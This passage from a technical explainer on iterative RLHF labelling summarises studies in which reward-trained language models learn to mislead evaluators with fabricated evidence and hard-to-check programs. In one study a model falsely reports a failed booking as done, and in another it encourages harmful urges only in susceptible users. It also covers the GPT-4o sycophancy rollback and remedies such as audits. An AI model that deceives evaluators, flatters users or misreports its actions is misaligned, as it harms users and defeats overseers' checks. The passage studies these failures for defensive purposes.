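In these examples, annotators make the same mistakes in every round. A generator trained to win approval might also lead them to make more mistakes, by producing errors that are harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two language models of about 7 billion parameters. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for policy training against a reward model.) One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve assigned problems.

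For the questions, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model based on users' comparisons of two models' responses on the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

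They then recruited 35 freelancers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after policy training without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
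|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the figures before and after training are comparable. If developers had used the students' judgements as second-round labels, almost half of these wrong programs would have been labelled good, compared with three in ten before training.

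The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test that an evaluator wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so lack of effort does not explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

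The result is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and describe major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, acknowledges that this new evidence is "not comprehensive". Real people made the judgements in the original study, so its outputs probably did mislead them, but the critique casts doubt on whether ordinary policy training would produce such outputs.

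In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a model's approval ratings and its use of misleading language both rose after policy training. More than 80% of its responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On questions about politics, vague qualifiers became more common by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and unverified claims and misleading half-truths by about 4% each. These results do not show that evaluators became worse at recognising errors.

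### Thumbs up from users

Feedback from users is free and arrives continuously, but users have less reason than paid annotators to check an answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, language models playing users gave a thumbs up or down to the latest policy's responses, and the researchers trained the policy directly on these binary labels, without a separate reward model.

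Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the policy tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as drug use, and gave better feedback when it encouraged them to act on it, so the policy learned to encourage them.

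All users rewarded bad behaviour in those first tests, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only some users easy to influence and gave the policy background information that hinted at each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful acts with them and behaved well with the rest. Disapproval from the other 98% did not prevent this, because a policy can respond differently to different users. Paid annotators are harder to target, since a policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its response.

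The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly:

- They mixed in human comparisons from existing safety datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell little, although the policy scored better on standard safety tests.
- They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the policy switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of it, which the filter was less likely to catch.

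Standard tests of flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when 2% of users were susceptible. All the users were simulated, and their instructions led them to reward harmful responses. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can produce if such users exist, but don't estimate how many there are.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

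Changes that look harmless one at a time can add up. For example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and each of three updates shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favour of flattery. The honest answer still scores higher after any one update, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. OpenAI says it tested many of its changes separately before combining them.

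OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem, and they included no test for flattery. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

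This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The case is better evidence about evaluation than about the effect of that data, because the experts disagreed with the users' approval and were right.

### Finding labelling errors

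A defect that every annotator misses does not show up in the labels, so developers need another source of information to detect it. The studies above did not test the following remedies over repeated rounds of labelling, and the case for them rests mostly on simple calculations.

#### Written criteria

A checklist can help annotators notice defects they would otherwise miss. For structures, it might include checking that material reaches every support and every load. If annotators using it caught the missed defect in the earlier example half the time, the reward model would learn to score structures with that defect about 0.5, and guidance at $\lambda = 1$ would leave 5 of them instead of 10. The true failure rate would be 7 out of 77, or 9.1%, compared with 14.6% without the checklist.

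A checklist covers only known defects. Its wording also needs testing, because labellers can misread it, as the chemists did with the question about DRD2. When the criteria change, developers have to relabel the affected samples before pooling the rounds, because the earlier labels follow the old criteria.

#### Independent labellers

If three people label each sample and each makes random mistakes 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But voting makes the labels worse when few people notice a defect. If one person in five notices it, a reward model trained on individual labels would learn a score of 0.8 for samples with the defect. Guidance with $\lambda = 5$ would then cut their frequency relative to good samples, which score 1, to about a third of its original value. A majority of three notices the defect only 10.4% of the time, which raises the score to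 0.90, and guidance cuts the relative frequency only to 58%. Developers can avoid this by training on the individual labels or by looking into every disagreement before settling it.

Agreement between labellers is weak evidence of accuracy. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between two people's judgements of the same program, but only 0.49 between a person's judgement and whether the program was correct. The evaluators probably shared shortcuts, such as running a few simple tests. A second labeller adds more information if they work differently from the first, for example with more time or better tools.

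#### Expert audits

An expert can check a random selection of the samples that annotators approved. In the example, annotators approve 80 of the 82 guided structures, and 10 of those 80 (12.5%) have the missed defect. Checking 23 approved structures gives the expert a 95% chance of finding at least one. The audit also corrects the estimated failure rate:

$$2.4\% + 97.6\% \times 12.5\% = 14.6\%.$$

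Failures that affect few users take longer to find. If a policy misbehaves in 2% of conversations, an auditor has to read about 149 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and more if the misbehaviour is hard to recognise. An auditor who suspects a particular group of users can find it much faster by sampling from that group.

Wrong labels remain in the training data after the defect is found. After two rounds of 100 labels, the pooled data in the example contain about 22 defective structures that annotators approved. If the expert adds 20 correctly labelled ones, approvals still slightly outnumber rejections, and the reward model would score the defect about 0.5. Developers therefore need to search the old batches for the defect and correct those labels.

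Experts can also be misled. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may make the same mistakes as their evaluators. Audits are safer when the expert can check outputs against something, such as a full set of tests for a program or a stress calculation for a structure. Audits must also affect decisions. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would block releases over behaviour concerns even when user tests looked good, and would give more weight to hands-on testing.

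#### Fixed test samples

When approval rises from one round to the next, the samples may have improved or the annotators may have become more lenient. Developers can tell these apart by mixing the same samples, unannounced, into every batch. If annotators approve more of the repeated samples than before, their standards have changed.

With 50 repeated samples, at least six labels must change, all in the same direction, for a result to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a test of this size can detect only large shifts. Annotators may also remember samples, so it helps to give each repeat to a different annotator.

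Relabelling the same samples in each round cannot reveal a defect that annotators have always missed, because they will miss it again. It also cannot show whether the newest outputs are more misleading than the old ones. Both problems require an audit of recent samples.

### Correct labels and a reward model that still goes wrong

Even perfect labels cover only the samples that people see, and after the first round the reward model influences which samples those are. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse policy training in which developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. They show that the policy can settle on poor outputs even when every label is correct, and call this "alignment collapse".

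#### The leader and the follower

Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the reward model's. Gauthier and colleagues treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads, because its outputs become the training data. The reward model follows, and retraining gives it the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that best fit the labels on those outputs. The leader's goal is to maximise

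$$F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)),$$

where $J$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty. A small change to the policy affects $F$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

The first term is the change in reward if the reward model stays fixed. The second is the change from retraining the reward model on different outputs. Ordinary policy training uses only the first.

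One might expect the second term to encourage a policy to manipulate the reward model into being generous. With correct labels, it does the opposite. Suppose the reward model minimises squared error and can add a constant to all its scores. If its average score on the policy's outputs were higher than their average true quality $U$, lowering the constant would reduce the error. After retraining, the two averages must therefore be equal, apart from small effects of regularisation, and

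$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Ordinary training rewards a policy for outputs that the reward model overrates, even though retraining the reward model will correct their scores. A policy that takes this retraining into account gains nothing from such outputs.

This argument assumes the labels are correct. If $U$ is only what annotators report, the same policy maximises their average approval, including their approval of samples whose defects they miss. The correction below therefore does not fix biased labels.

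#### The influence term and its correction

To see how a single output affects retraining, Gauthier and colleagues use an influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}(x,a) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\, \ell(x,a;\phi^*).$$

It measures how the reward model's parameters would change if the output $a$ to prompt $x$ counted slightly more in training. Here $\ell$ is the loss on that output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The researchers prove that following both terms of the gradient is the same as ordinary policy training with the reward

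$$\tilde r(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) + \langle \bar g,\, \mathcal{I}(x,a)\rangle,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the score with respect to $\phi$ over the policy's outputs. The added term measures how much training on this output would raise or lower the policy's average score.

Computing $H^{-1}$ is impractical for a large network. The researchers simplify by leaving it out and considering only how training on an output changes that output's own score. With squared error, the correction becomes

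$$-\gamma\,(\hat r - U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi \hat r\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. Suppose one response scores 8 but is really worth 5, and another scores 6 and is worth 6. If the squared gradient is 2 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the first response drops to 5 and the second stays at 6. Ordinary training would favour the first and corrected training the second.

This version needs the true quality $U$ of every candidate response. A second version estimates the correction from the reward model's latest update. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the old score was probably too high and the new one may still be, so the method lowers it further:

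$$\hat r_t + \gamma\,(\hat r_t - \hat r_{t-1}).$$

Averaging the scores from two rounds, as Kim and colleagues did for structures, is the same formula with $\gamma = -\tfrac12$. Averaging moves the score halfway back to the old reward model's, while a positive $\gamma$ moves it past the new one's. This amplifies real corrections but also noise. If the two scores have independent random errors with variance $v$, the average has variance $0.5v$ and the formula with $\gamma = 0.5$ has variance $2.5v$. With reward models trained on a few dozen labels, the added noise could easily cancel the benefit.

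#### How training gets stuck

The simplest toy experiment replaces the language model with a policy that outputs a list of 50 numbers. Only the first three are meant to matter, and true quality peaks at one particular combination of values. The reward model is linear, so it can represent a direction of improvement but not a peak. Under ordinary repeated training, the policy increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers, and true quality fell. With the correction, the policy came close to the peak.

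Gauthier and colleagues also solve an idealised version in which the policy fully optimises against the reward model each round. The policy's output then always lies along the reward model's current vector. Labels on that output can change the vector's length but not its direction, so the initial error in direction is never corrected.

A two-dimensional example using their formulas shows the result. True quality is $10\,e^{-0.3 d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the point (3, 1), and the reward model starts out pointing along the horizontal axis. With $\beta = 0.2$ and no weight decay, the policy settles at about (4.45, 0), where true quality is 4.0. The best point on the axis has a quality of 7.4, and the peak has 10. At (4.45, 0), the reward model predicts exactly 4.0, so testing its accuracy on the policy's own outputs would find no error. Only labels on outputs away from the axis could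 show that better ones exist.

#### Capacity and memory

In a second toy experiment, the reward model was a small neural network and outputs had 10 dimensions. The simulation ran for 4,000 rounds, each adding five new labels, and the reward model trained on only the latest 50 labels. Under ordinary training, the policy first improved and then drifted away from the best output. With the correction, which used the true quality of each output, the policy reached the best output.

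Two simpler changes also helped ordinary training:

- Widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units, which raises the number of parameters from about 1,400 to 69,000, largely eliminated the collapse.
- Keeping every label from the start let the policy approach the best output even with the small reward model. Keeping the latest 500 instead of the latest 50 did not reliably help.

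A small reward model with little memory can fit recent outputs only by changing its scores for other outputs, and it has no old labels to keep those scores accurate. The policy then moves to outputs that the reward model has started to overrate. Gauthier and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their appendix, where the policy has already moved on by the time retraining corrects an error. That account fits a simulation with correct labels better than does the claim in their main text that retraining reinforces the exploited errors.

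#### The language model test

Gauthier and colleagues also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds. In each round, the model generated eight responses to one prompt, the method under test selected one, and the model trained on that response. A frozen language model of the same size provided the preference labels used to update the reward model.

The researchers then compared the resulting policies on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged which of two answers was better without being told their source.

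| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with oracle access, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction without oracle access, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Correction with oracle access, against correction without it | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The version with oracle access had a large advantage, but it consulted the frozen model about all eight candidates in every round, or 4,000 in total, while ordinary training used only the 500 labels for the chosen responses. A fairer test would let ordinary training use the extra labels too, for example to update its reward model. Some of the corrected policy's answers also avoided false claims by declining to give information.

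Developers could use only the version without oracle access, and its advantage is small. The one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, but a two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the correction hurts, would give about 0.057. Each method had a single training run, so the test accounts for chance differences between questions but not between runs.

Model-made labels limit what the experiment can show. The frozen model, a small language model, rated each response by the probability it assigned to the text, so the "correct" labels favour probable text rather than true text. The published comparisons also omit the policy from before training, so they do not show that ordinary training made it worse. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. The experiment took about 10 hours, and everything except the judging ran on a laptop.

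#### Why other simulations improved with more rounds

Repeated labelling helped in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues and in the fish experiment, where the labels were also assumed to be right. Several differences between the setups could explain this.

| Experiment | Rounds | New labels per round | Labels kept | Result without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, small network | 4,000 | 5 | Latest 50 | Improved, then drifted away |
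| Same, wider network | 4,000 | 5 | Latest 50 | Collapse largely gone |
| Same, small network | 4,000 | 5 | All | Approached the best output |
| Wolf and colleagues, pooled labels | 4 | 1,000 | All | Improved, mostly in the first three rounds |
| Yoon and colleagues, fish | 3 | 20 | All | Bad images fell from 17.8% to 2.2% |

Retained data is the most likely explanation. Pooling worked best for Wolf and colleagues, and keeping all labels was enough to prevent most of the collapse in the toy experiment. The number of rounds matters less by itself, since 4,000 rounds with a full history went well. But more rounds give a policy more chances to find errors, and three or four may be too few to reveal a slow drift.

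The evidence on capacity supports the same conclusion. Wolf and colleagues used pretrained reward models with at least 70 million parameters, and larger ones did better. In the language model test by Gauthier and colleagues, only the reward model's last layer was trained, using each comparison as it arrived. The toy experiments give reason to expect problems under those conditions, and the researchers did not test whether a fully trainable reward model with a complete history would do as well as their correction.

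The starting point of each round also differs. Gauthier and colleagues started each round from the latest policy. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, doing this led to overoptimisation that later rounds could not undo. Guidance leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but an error in one round's reward model can still affect later rounds through the labels, as with false rejections.

Developers with a few hundred labels can keep them all and use a pretrained reward model with little effort, so it makes sense to try both before adding a correction term. Keeping every label also keeps every systematic mistake, so it becomes more important to audit the old batches as well as the new ones.
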